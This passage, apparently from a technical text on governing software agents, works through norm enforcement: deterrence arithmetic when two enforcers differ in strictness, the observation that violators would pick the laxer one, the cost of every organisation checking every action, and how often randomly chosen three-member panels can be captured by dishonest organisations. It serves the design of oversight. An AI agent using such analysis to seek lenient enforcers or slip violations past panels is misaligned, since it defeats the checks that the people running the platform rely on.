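Several enforcers may also interpret the same norm differently. Suppose that a violation gains 2, the sanction is 10, and two enforcers each oversee half the agents. The first detects and proves 30% of violations, and the second only 10% because it demands stronger evidence. The average is 20%, which is the minimum for deterrence. But violators under the first enforcer face an expected sanction of 3, while those under the second face only 1 and still profit. If agents can choose their enforcer, violators will prefer the second.

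Identical software can prevent differences in judgment when a rule leaves nothing to interpret, such as a limit on the number of queries, but it can't ensure that two human judges agree on whether a seller packed a parcel properly. Criado and colleagues leave ambiguous norms and violations outside the platform to future work. A single court of appeal could make judgments more consistent while hearing only some of the cases, though it could become overloaded too.

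### Checking the same action more than once

Organisations that don't trust one another may each want to check every action, as in the shared-record experiment in the simulated town. With *k* organisations and *N* actions, that requires *kN* checks. Repeating the checks protects the organisations against a dishonest enforcer, but it doesn't reduce the load on each enforcer, because every organisation makes as many checks as a single central enforcer would.

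Suppose that each organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day. The table shows how the number of checks grows as organisations join.

| Organisations | Actions a day | Checks by each organisation | Total checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 30 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 9,000,000 |

Ten times as many organisations make a hundred times as many checks in total. They could reduce this number by choosing three organisations at random to check each action. With 30 organisations, that makes 900,000 checks a day, or 30,000 each, the same as each made when there were only three.

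Random panels are less secure than checks by everybody. Suppose that three of the 30 organisations are dishonest. If all three members of a panel must approve an action, a violation gets through only when all three are dishonest, which happens in about one panel in 4,060. But 28% of panels include at least one dishonest organisation, which could block a lawful action. If two votes out of three are enough, dishonest organisations control about 2% of panels, where they can approve violations or block lawful actions.
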